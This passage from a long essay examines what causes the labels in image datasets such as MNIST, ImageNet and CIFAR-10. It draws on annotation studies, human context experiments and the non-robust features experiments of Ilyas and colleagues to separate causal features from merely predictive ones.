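This history gives each view some support. Schölkopf and colleagues are right that an intention came before each image. The printed instruction caused the image through the writer, and it also caused the label through the records, to the extent that the label records that instruction. This matches the structure of the Agnostic Hypothesis, although the common cause is only a digit on a form. Eric is right to the extent that a label records what a checker saw in the image.

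The two views differ only when the writer's intention and the reader's answer do, as when a writer copied a printed 7 and produced something that looks like a 1. The label for that image is a reader's answer if a checker changed it to 1, and a record of the instruction if the checker left it as 7. If checkers discarded such images, only digits on which writer and reader agreed would remain. Provided that checkers could overrule the form, the hand check makes it more accurate to describe the stored labels as readers' answers, though it makes a difference to very few of them.

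### What each view makes of a "causal feature"

If the label is the writer's intention, no feature of the image causes it. The slant, strokes and ink are effects of the intention, and also of the writer's habits and pen. The top bar is then as non-causal as the faintest speckle from the scanner, just as the cow's outline is non-causal when the label is a fact about the animal. Anyone who objects to networks using non-causal features would therefore have to object to their using the top bar.

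Anyone who takes this view needs another way to separate good features from bad ones. One option is to check whether a feature's link to the intention stays the same from writer to writer. This is hard to do with MNIST because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, its makers shuffled the data so that the training and test images would contain similar mixes of writers, which discarded information about what is stable across writers.

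Under the Agnostic Hypothesis, hidden factors behind the image cause the label, and a feature of the image is at most a trace of one of them. The top bar might be a trace of a factor that affects the label, and the speckle a trace of one that doesn't. This distinguishes the two features only for someone who already knows which factors affect the label. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the causal features in their diagram cannot be identified from the data it describes, even if the data include interventions on the domain, such as the camera angle. Different choices of causal features fit these data equally well.

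If the label is the reader's answer, its causes are whatever changes that answer. Closing the top of a 7 into a loop changes the answer, but making the stroke slightly thicker does not. A slight tilt probably makes no difference either, while turning the 7 upside down would make it look more like an L. Experiments can test these causes directly, unlike a hidden factor or a past intention.

### Asking readers again

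Chalupka and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST digits. For the digit 7, the behaviour of interest was whether a person would say that an image contained a 7, so the visual cause was whatever separated the images people call 7s from the rest. They trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 5,000 images each, half showing that digit and half showing other digits.

Each network then served as a manipulator that altered 1,000 of its own training images. The manipulator for 7 changed images of other digits to make the network classify them as 7s, and changed images of 7s to make it stop doing so. The search balanced bringing the network's output close to the target against keeping the pixels close to the original.

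Each round produced 10,000 altered images. Chalupka and colleagues mixed them together and showed them, 25 at a time, to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who typed in each digit, or a question mark if they could not guess. Two hundred workers labelled 250 images each, so five people read every image, and the majority decided whether it showed the target digit. As in the simulation with bars, the researchers then added the newly labelled images to the training data and began another round. Their published examples run from iteration 0 to iteration 5, and those from iteration 1 come from networks trained only on unaltered digits. The last examples therefore seem to draw on four rounds of answers, or 200,000 readings.

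As the rounds went on, failures became less common and the changes to the images became larger. In the simulation with bars, the size of the changes had stayed about the same, because a few pixels can add or remove a bar. But to make a 9 look like a 0 to people, whole strokes have to be removed or added. The early networks had not been trained on 9s with a few odd pixels, so they could classify one as a 0 when people did not. Each such failure was added to the training data as a near-copy of a 9 with the label "not 0". As these examples built up, the networks learned to reject near-copies, and the closest image that they would classify as a 0 was further from the original.

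The procedure finds causes of the label because each altered image is an intervention on the pixels alone. Adding a stroke to the scan changes nothing about what the writer did. The old MNIST label describes the image before the change, so a new reader's answer is needed to show whether the stroke matters. That answer is an effect of the altered image, so the result holds whether the old label recorded the writer's intention or a reader's judgment.

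Each test covers a whole edit, which may shorten the top bar, thicken the stem and darken a corner at once. If people then stop seeing a 7, the changes together were enough, but somebody would have to undo them one at a time and ask again to find out which ones mattered. The vote also recorded only "target digit" or "not target digit", so turning a 7 into an unreadable smudge counted as a success, just as turning it into a 9 did. Chalupka and colleagues assumed for simplicity that everyone gives the same answer to a given image, and a majority vote hides the images on which people disagree.

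### Whether fooled classifiers count against the reader's view

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* objects to the view that images cause labels. If they do, the link from image to label should be stable, yet the mapping that classifiers learn often changes between settings and is easy to fool.

This confuses the stability of people's answers with the stability of a function that a network has learned from a limited number of them. Suppose an attacker adds faint speckle to the scanned 7 and a network answers 3, while readers still answer 7. The readers' rule has not changed, and the network has departed from it. The speckled image counts as an adversarial example only if people's answers stay the same, so it can hardly be evidence that those answers are unstable.

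Schölkopf and colleagues expect P(label | image) to carry over to new images when the image is the cause, but they warn that a learned rule may still need to change. A program trained on finite data may learn a simple function that fits well where the training images were common and badly elsewhere. For digits, nearly all possible images fall outside the regions where training images were common. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels allows about 10^236 images even if each pixel can only be black or white, and MNIST has 60,000 training images.

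Eric has the same worry. When Irma concludes that standard training should do well at predicting annotations, he replies that it could still do badly if there is too little data, the network has too little capacity, or new images are unlike the training images. Irma later adds that training tends to find the simplest rule that fits, and that spurious patterns are often simpler than the real ones. In her example, the correct rule multiplies a cause by a million, while another rule divides an effect by roughly a million and fits the same small dataset. Training that favors small coefficients will yield the rule based on the effect.

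The Agnostic Hypothesis also has to explain why networks can be fooled. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* says this happens because the part of the network that extracts features can't infer the hidden factors accurately. On this account, the error is in the learned function, and Eric could equally say that the network imitates readers inaccurately.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) links fooling a classifier to causal direction more cautiously. It describes attacks as interventions that expose how fragile P(label | image) is in anticausal problems. It suggests that adversarial examples should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a classifier predicts an effect from its cause. As support, it cites a defence that models how each class produces images instead of predicting the class directly from the image.

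"Impossible" is too strong, because in the simulation with bars the picture determined the correct causal label by construction, and many of the first edits still fooled the network. "Harder to find" could be true in general, but MNIST can't provide the evidence. Writers and readers agree about nearly all of its digits, so replacing every reader's answer with the writer's intention would change very few labels. Training on either set would produce much the same network, and an attacker could fool it about as easily. How easily the network is fooled is therefore almost no evidence about whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image.

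The objection is stronger when the setting changes, because Eric assumes that readers share a rule, and sometimes they don't. In parts of Europe, people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which a reader in the United States may take for a 7. If one dataset has German annotators and another has American ones, P(answer | image) differs between them. Showing the same images to both groups would test this directly, whereas a network's errors could have other causes.

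### A colour that comes from the label

Arjovsky and colleagues also built Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST in which the label certainly does cause a feature of the image. A program gives the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. It then chooses a colour based on the resulting label, normally green for 0 and red for 1. It reverses the colour for 20% of images in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. A 7 will probably get the label 1, and in training it will probably be red.

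A rule based only on colour would be right for about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while a rule based only on the digit would be right for 75% of both. A network trained in the usual way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which searches for features for which the same rule works best in both training sets, scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test.

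Repainting a red 7 green would not change its label, because the program set the label before the colour. Colour is therefore non-causal here, for a reason unrelated to human perception. People asked whether the digit was 5 or higher would ignore the colour, but they would also disagree with about a quarter of the labels. The grass behind a photographed cow is a different case, because the label did not cause it to be there.

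The causal status of the digit's shape is less certain than that of its colour. The program generates the new label from the class already stored in MNIST, without using the shape. The shape therefore causes the new label only if it caused the stored class, which depends on what the people who checked the digits did when a 7 looked like a 1.

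## ImageNet: search queries, yes-or-no questions and backgrounds

The program behind Colored MNIST assigned each picture a label and then coloured the picture to match. ImageNet's makers also started with the label, but they searched for existing pictures to fit it. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts. Most researchers use a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.4 million images.

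*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers built the dataset. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each class, they typed the name and its synonyms into several search engines, sometimes adding the broader category ("whippet dog") or translating the words into other languages. The search engines were only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets*, so people had to filter the results.

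To clean the data, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained an object of that class. The instructions were to ignore clutter and anything that partly hid the object. About ten workers saw each picture, according to *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), and a picture stayed if a large enough majority clicked on it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers only had to confirm a label the search had already supplied, rather than say what the picture showed.

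### The label comes before the picture

When someone photographs their whippet and captions the picture "my whippet", the dog causes the picture through the camera and the caption through the photographer's knowledge of the dog. A search for "whippet" matches the caption and returns the picture. Workers then compare the picture with the class name, and if enough of them click to confirm a match, the picture enters the dataset as "whippet". In a causal graph, arrows therefore run from the picture and the class name to the workers' answer, but the label is copied from the class name.

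Suppose someone had edited the dog into a greyhound before the workers saw the picture. The workers would have either rejected it or missed the difference and kept it as a whippet, because they had no way to answer "greyhound". The intervention test therefore has to apply to their yes-or-no answer, which decides whether the picture enters the dataset.

This weakens the argument that every predictive pattern causes the label, because that argument assumed the scene affects the answer only through the pixels. The scene still affects the workers' clicks only through the pixels, but the stored label also depends on the words of the photographer, who saw the dog. Like the rustling tree in the bar example, those words carry information about the scene to the label without passing through the picture.

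There is some evidence that this happens. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that workers could not tell apart and for which they accepted both names for pictures from either class. Networks could still separate some of these pairs well, probably because the search results for the two classes hardly overlapped. The networks must have relied on visible differences that the workers had not used. For other pairs, no network did much better than chance, probably because the search had returned a mix of both classes and the workers had not rejected the wrong pictures.

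Backgrounds can become linked to labels in the same way. Suppose searches for "cow" and "camel" each return 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show the right animal. Of those, 80 of the cows and five of the camels are on grass. If the workers look only at the animals and never make a mistake, they will keep the 100 cows and 100 camels. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass and "camel" otherwise will be right about 175 of the 200, even though replacing the grass with sand would not have changed any of the workers' answers. The association comes from where cows live, what people choose to photograph and which photographs the search engine returns.

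Keyword search already links pictures to class names before anyone checks them. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes 1.45 million Flickr pictures collected for 100 of ImageNet's classes and labelled only with the search keyword. When the researchers inspected samples, between 10% and 50% of the labels were right, depending on the class. Assigning the 100 names at random would get about 1% right at best.

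### How the answer depends on the question and the annotator

A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who click on it when asked about its class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), while repeating ImageNet's procedure on new photographs from Flickr. At least ten workers saw each picture, in grids of 48 that also included some original ImageNet pictures. The researchers then built three test sets of 10,000 pictures each, ten per class, and removed any wrong labels they noticed.

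One test set matched the selection frequencies of the original pictures as closely as possible, with an average of 0.73, and networks were 11.8 percentage points less accurate on it than on the originals. A second used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, which gave an average of 0.85 and a loss of 3.2 points. The third contained the pictures that workers had selected most often, with an average of 0.93, and networks were 2.1 points more accurate on it than on the originals. All the pictures came from the same pool and had passed the same check for errors. Differences in how readily people saw the named object in them were enough to move accuracy by about 14 points.

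Selection frequency depends on who answers. The original pictures averaged 0.71 in this experiment, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, got 0.85. They used the same task but screened the workers, changed the mix of pictures in each grid and collected 40 answers per picture.

Engstrom and colleagues also think that measurement noise caused most of the 11.8-point loss. A picture that only half of all workers would accept gets clicks from at least eight out of ten workers about 5% of the time. Such pictures were common among the new candidates but rare among the originals, which workers had already filtered once. Matching the two groups on noisy counts therefore selected new pictures that were harder than they seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the loss remained unexplained. *The Impact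 of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead links the loss to pictures that have several valid labels.

Tsipras and colleagues compared two ways of asking workers about ImageNet labels. For each of 10,000 pictures, they gathered about 14 possible labels from the original label and the best guesses of ten networks. They first asked workers whether each label fit the picture, one label at a time, as ImageNet's makers had done. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one. Even when a picture seemed to contain only one object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for it.

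The researchers then showed new workers the most plausible labels together and asked them to pick one label for each object and say which object was the main one. The workers settled on far fewer labels, but their choice for the main object matched the ImageNet label in only about 80% of pictures. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

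Networks still predicted the ImageNet label for those 650 pictures much better than picking one of the objects at random would. For example, pictures in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show soldiers whose uniforms are more prominent than the helmets, and "military uniform" is also a class. Pictures found by searching for uniforms rarely contain the helmet, so a network scores well by answering "pickelhaube" whenever it sees both. The workers would accept either name, but here the network has learned to predict which search term somebody used to find the picture.

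A single stored answer also hides disagreement. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which records the proportion of people who chose each category for each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A blurry animal might get 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" instead of just "cat". Networks given further training on these proportions predicted the spread of people's answers better than networks trained on single labels. With such proportions, the intervention test can also detect an edit that lowers "cat" from 70% to 55%, which a majority vote would miss.

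### Wrong labels as an objection

Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. The annotators drew boxes around objects and could consult definitions, reference photographs and several networks' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures with no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had several valid labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers an earlier round of relabelling for 625 classes, put the share of pictures with no valid class at about 5%.

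Wrong labels are even more common in test sets made from pictures that networks misclassify. ImageNet-Hard is such a set, and about half of its 10,980 pictures come from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared the labels of 5,464 of them with the new annotations and found that 32% of these pictures had no correct label.

Networks reproduce some of the errors. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, gave the original label to about 43,940 pictures. Its reported accuracies imply that the annotators had confirmed the label for at most 42,570 of these. It must therefore have given the rejected label to at least 1,370, or about a third, of the roughly 4,150 pictures that the annotators had assigned to a different class. The training pictures came from the same kind of search and probably contain the same mix-ups. The annotators were not wildlife experts, though,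 so the network and the original label may sometimes have been right.

These errors strengthen the earlier objection that a label stands for a fact about the animal, and no feature of the photograph causes that fact. If a label can be mistaken, it is presumably meant to record what is in the picture, not just how a few workers perceived it.

The best reply is that a label's purpose is different from its cause. A bathroom scale is for measuring weight, and it can be wrong, but the compression of its spring causes the reading either way. When we call a label wrong, we are comparing it with a better answer, which usually also comes from someone looking at the picture. The new annotators, for example, saw that an ImageNet photograph labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. The proposal can therefore use the labelling function of careful people who have time, the full list of classes and some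 reference photographs, since editing the bridge in the photograph would change their answers too.

We probably prefer careful answers only because they are more often true. That explains why we choose one group of annotators over another, but it doesn't add an arrow from the bridge to the answer that bypasses the photograph. The choice of annotators does affect which features count as causes. A small difference between two breeds of terrier may affect a breeder's answer but not a Mechanical Turk worker's. Suggestions from networks can matter too. In an earlier case study on difficult pictures, the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with theirs.

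The reply doesn't work for every correction. Volkov and colleagues changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a North American snake that looks almost the same to anyone but an expert. They confirmed the change by searching the web for the photograph and tracing it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If an expert could identify the snake from the picture, the expert's answer could serve as the standard. If nobody could, nothing visible in the picture caused the corrected label, which is then more like a biopsy result than a perceptual judgment.

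### Parts of the object in Salient ImageNet

Grass behind a cow is a standard example of a spurious feature. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Causal ImageNet*, looked for many more examples by asking people about the patterns a network had learned. They used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on deliberately perturbed pictures, because people find the internal features of such networks easier to recognise. Its second-to-last layer turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, which Singla and Feizi call neural features.

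They measured the importance of feature j for class i by multiplying two numbers:

importance of j for i = (average value of feature j in pictures that the network assigns to class i) × (weight of feature j in the network's score for class i)

They chose 232 classes, mostly ones on which networks did particularly well or badly, and took the five most important features for each. This gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

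For each pair, workers saw the five pictures in which the feature had its highest values. Heatmaps marked in red where the feature responded most, and altered copies of the pictures exaggerated the pattern. A second panel gave the name and definition of the class, with links to Wikipedia and three example pictures. The workers said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair. Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background.

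The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and the 160 came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five features spurious. For each feature, Singla and Feizi then collected the 65 training pictures from its class that had the highest values, along with their heatmaps, for a total of 52,521 pictures. To check that a feature picked out the same thing across its 65 pictures, they asked workers to compare the five with the highest values and the five with the lowest. Most workers saw the same pattern in both groups for 152 of the 160 spurious features.

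The heatmaps made it possible to add random noise mainly to one region of a picture. An ordinary network correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise in a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in a region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some region of the object. Over all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in object regions.

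The first version of the paper calls parts of the object "causal" and describes spurious features as "causally unrelated to the true label". The version published at ICLR in 2022 replaces "causal" with "core" and renames the dataset Salient ImageNet, but keeps the same test for sorting features and the same counts. "Core" is the better word because the workers had only said which thing a highlighted patch belonged to, and nobody had changed a picture to see whether people would name it differently.

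The noise experiments don't fill this gap, since they tested only networks. Singla and Feizi chose a noise level that preserves the picture's content, so people would presumably still have answered "drake" wherever the noise was. They want networks to lose accuracy when noise covers a core region, but a network that answered as people do would lose little accuracy whether the noise covered that region or another.

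An appendix to the later version describes a first attempt that was closer to the intervention test. The workers' instructions defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers called a dog's limbs spurious, since people can still recognise a dog without them. Singla and Feizi wanted limbs to count as core, so they redefined core attributes as parts of the object.

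The workers had applied the first definition correctly. A dog's limbs are like one of two horizontal bars in the same picture. Removing them changes nothing because the head is enough, but if a fence hid everything else, the limbs might be enough by themselves. Being part of an object and being something people use to recognise it are different criteria, and all four combinations occur:

| | People use it to name the object | People do not use it |
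|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | A dog's head | A dog's limbs when its head is in full view |
| Not part of the object | The keys around a space bar | Compression traces |

The space bar shows how much the difference can matter. The workers correctly said that the keys around it are separate objects, but few people would know what to call a space bar cut out of its keyboard, because it is just a blank strip of plastic.

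Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition, under which a spurious attribute adds no information about the label once we know the core attributes. The example of the two snakes would violate this condition if their surroundings differed, because the plants around them could help distinguish Utah from the Sahara even when the animals look the same.

### Backgrounds that people use

Psychologists can test directly whether backgrounds affect people's answers. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten experiments with 80 people in each, using 2,259 images of objects from 55 categories. Participants first saw a box marking where the object would be. They then saw the picture, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and typed one word for the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had seen the whole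 picture without a time limit.

When participants saw only the object and the rest of its rectangular box, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole picture multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce this benefit, but replacing them with a texture that had similar low-level statistics and no recognisable content made people slightly less accurate than showing no surroundings. People seem to have used what the surroundings depicted, such as a desk, not just their colours and edges.

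In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report the experiment closest to the intervention test. They cut out objects and pasted them into other pictures, which had originally shown either the same kind of object or a different kind. They give the percentage of objects that people named correctly. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.

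| Object size | Original picture | Pasted on a matching background | Pasted on a mismatched background | Object's box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 7–9 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |

Pasting lowers accuracy even when the background matches, probably because it creates odd edges and wrong relative sizes. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two pasted conditions. Changing from a matching to a mismatched background lowered people's accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points, with standard errors below 3 points. A mismatched background was also worse than almost no background at every size, so surroundings can mislead people as well as help them.

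Bomatter and colleagues found similar effects with 400 people per experiment, using computer-generated rooms in which they could change one thing at a time. People were slightly worse at naming a small object when it was lifted 25 centimetres into the air, unsupported, than when it appeared on plain grey. They were worse still at naming objects placed at mid-height on unlikely walls, windows or doorways.

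Some backgrounds therefore cause people's answers, according to the intervention test. The effect on ImageNet's labels was probably smaller, because its workers could look for longer than 200 milliseconds and already knew which object to look for. But people sometimes rely on the background even when they have more time. Volkov and colleagues at first asked their annotators to label every visible object. The annotators zoomed in and found objects only a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from context, including a minivan in a picture of a balloon. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator had looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Nobody swapped the backgrounds in those pictures, but the annotators probably could not have named the minivan if the road around it had been replaced with sea.

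Workers who use context would also strengthen the association between backgrounds and labels. Suppose half of the candidate pictures for a class had matching backgrounds and half had mismatched ones. At the rates in the table for objects of about four degrees, workers would accept 66.0% of the matching pictures and 38.8% of the mismatched ones, so 63% of the pictures they kept would have matching backgrounds. Context probably affected ImageNet's workers less than this, but any effect would add to the association that the search had already produced.

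Evaluations of networks can go wrong if they ignore how people use context. Volkov and colleagues cropped their images to the boxes around single objects, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. They scored its prediction for each crop against the label that annotators had given after seeing the whole image. For some small objects, people who saw only the crop would probably not have given that label either, so part of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the network.

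A network that uses the keys around a space bar is doing what people do, even though Salient ImageNet counts those keys as spurious. A network that needs the water to recognise a large, clear drake is probably relying on the background more than people would. In the pasted pictures with the largest objects, people scored 11.7 points lower with a mismatched background than with a matching one, while CRTNet and CATNet, two networks designed to use context, scored 21.3 and 31.3 points lower. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list of names while people could type any word. Still, the background seems to be a cause of people's answers that these networks rely on too heavily. That is a different fault from relying on a pattern that has no effect on people.

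## Relabelled images: patterns that predict people's labels but do not change them

Anyone can see the water behind a duck, replace it and ask people to label the picture again. The faint patterns involved in adversarial perturbations are harder to study because nobody can point to them in a picture. Many researchers doubted that they were patterns in the pictures at all. They thought a perturbation exploited an accident in the network, such as a quirk of the particular pictures it had trained on, and had nothing to do with dogs or ships. Ilyas and colleagues tested this view by building training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

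### Training a network on wrong labels

They used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs, frogs and ships, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary pictures and labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Change each picture slightly, so that the network gives the target class as its answer.
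4. Store the altered picture with the target class as its label, train a new network on these pairs alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their original labels.

In the third step, an algorithm calculates how changing each pixel value would affect the network's answer, then adjusts every value slightly to move the answer toward the intended one. It repeats this 100 times while keeping the total change within a limit. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a total change of 0.5 spread evenly would alter each value by 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

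Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target version, each picture gets a class at random, so what it visibly shows has no connection with its new label. In the fixed-shift version, each class gets the label of the next class on the list, so every deer becomes a "dog" and every dog becomes a "frog". The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
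|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dogs. If its test set has the same number of pictures from each class, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training on either altered set would not produce such a network, because random targets make all the labels about equally common and the fixed shift gives the dogs a different label.

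The fixed-shift accuracies are lower, but they are better evidence. Every training picture that visibly showed a dog was labelled "frog", so a new network that relied on visible shapes would label an ordinary photograph of a dog "frog", while one that relied on the faint patterns would label it "dog". On CIFAR-10, the network gave the ordinary label to 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted label to 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues also computed perturbations using an adversarially trained network, which makes less use of faint patterns. A new network trained on those pictures gave the ordinary label to 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%.

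### What caused each label

The labels in this experiment have different causes at different stages. The first network learned from the original labels, which came from web searches whose results people had checked. In the altered training set, a random draw or a fixed rule determined the label, and an algorithm then changed the pixels to match it. No annotator labelled the altered pictures. The label therefore causes the pattern, much as it caused the colour in Colored MNIST. The test labels come from the original collection process.

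In the fixed-shift version, a new network that relied on the visible content of its training pictures would give ordinary dogs the wrong label. The network still recognised ordinary dogs, so it must have found something in their photographs that resembles what the algorithm adds when its target is "dog". The faint patterns are therefore predictive features of the original data, not accidents of one network.

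Predicting the labels does not show that these patterns influenced any annotator. The vertical bar in the bar pictures also predicted the answers without affecting them, and a test score depends only on the pixels and the stored labels.

### What people would have answered

The researchers already had the edited pictures that the intervention test requires, but completing the test would have meant showing people the dog with the faint "frog" pattern and asking what it was. If people answered "dog" as often as they did for the unedited picture, the pattern would only correlate with their answers.

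Ilyas and colleagues write that "humans still recognize the original class" and show samples that look nearly the same as the originals, but they report no experiment with people. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on medical images and likewise assume that a trained radiologist would see unchanged images with wrong labels. Both experiments measured how well the patterns predict labels and assumed that the patterns don't influence people's labels. That assumption is reasonable for a large, clear dog but less safe for a blurry animal that half of all viewers already call a cat, and some small perturbations do change people's answers.

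*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of these results, calls the features non-robust in the sense that people cannot recognise them, perhaps because human vision is not sharp enough. But the intervention test depends only on whether people respond to a pattern, which is different from recognising it. A viewer might be swayed by a texture without being able to pick it out, or might see the blocks left by heavy compression and ignore them.

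An example shows why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon. Suppose one measurement of a picture averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another averages 0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each measurement alone classifies about 97.7% of pictures correctly, so training that rewards only accuracy does not favor the first. But an adversary who can shift either measurement by 0.02 hardly affects the first, while on the second the same shift turns a typical dog's value into a typical cat's. Ilyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for bell-shaped distributions, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the adversary's measure of distance and the measure that suits the data. People chose the adversary's measure because changes that are small under it are supposed to look small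 to them.

This partly supports the deflationary reading of "non-causal", since nothing in the data shows that the second measurement is inferior. But a limit on pixel changes is only a rough substitute for people's answers. Grass behind a cow is a robust feature by this standard, because faint pixel changes can't turn it into sand, yet people may ignore the grass when the cow is large and clear. "Non-robust" and "non-causal" therefore describe different sets of features, even if they overlap a great deal.

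### Where the patterns could come from

If annotators did not use the patterns, something else must connect the patterns with the labels. It could be the object's surface. Short hair leaves a fine texture in a photograph whoever takes it, and Stojnić and colleagues mention zebra patterns as an example of something networks can detect from a picture's spatial frequencies. It could also be the camera, the compression, or the search that gathered the pictures, because different search terms may lead to websites that process their photographs differently.

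To separate the effect of the camera from that of the scene, Ramos and colleagues collected 730 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same thing from the same angle without flash, taken once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier. Stojnić and colleagues used these pairs to measure how much the type of camera interferes when a network matches pictures of the same object. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The camera interfered most after training on the set with the strongest association. Networks therefore seem to pick up camera traces partly because the traces predict what a picture shows. This evidence is imperfect because strengthening the association also changed the mix of topics.

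The recompression experiment by Stojnić and colleagues included a version in which compression settings were unrelated to image classes. A network trained on these images encoded hardly any information about the settings, less than a network trained on the original ImageNet did. This suggests that compression settings and classes are linked in the original ImageNet and that networks learn the link.

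They also trained networks on pictures of ImageNet's classes made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way. No camera had taken these pictures, and their compression could not predict the class, yet the networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training pictures. It may also be that a network which relies on the fine texture of fur reacts to compression simply because compression damages that texture.

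Web searches cannot be the only source of the faint patterns. Mouton and colleagues used five collections of medical pictures, such as X-rays and microscope images, that nobody had gathered by searching the web for class names. Networks trained only on the faint patterns still scored 59.24% on tissue samples, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%.

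None of these studies shows how much each source contributes to the patterns that adversarial perturbations use. One could test compression's contribution by repeating the fixed-shift experiment on pictures recompressed independently of their class. If accuracy fell well below 43.7%, compression would probably account for much of the effect, unless the recompression had also erased fine texture from the objects.

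The source of a pattern also affects how long it remains useful. Fur will still appear in new pictures of an animal, but a compression trace stops predicting the label when a website changes its software. Ilyas and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on a newer set of pictures that Recht and colleagues built to resemble the original test set. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-shift network 44%, so the patterns were useful beyond the original test set. But the newer pictures came from the same large pool of web images and may have the same camera and compression traces.

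Harsher changes to the pictures reduce accuracy more. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded the medical test pictures, an ordinary network's accuracy on the tissue samples fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. The faint patterns helped on unchanged pictures and probably hurt on changed ones. Fine texture and compression traces would both have this effect, so the result does not distinguish between them.

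### Three doubts about the experiment

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment, along with replies from the original researchers. Some of the comments offer other explanations of what the new networks learned.

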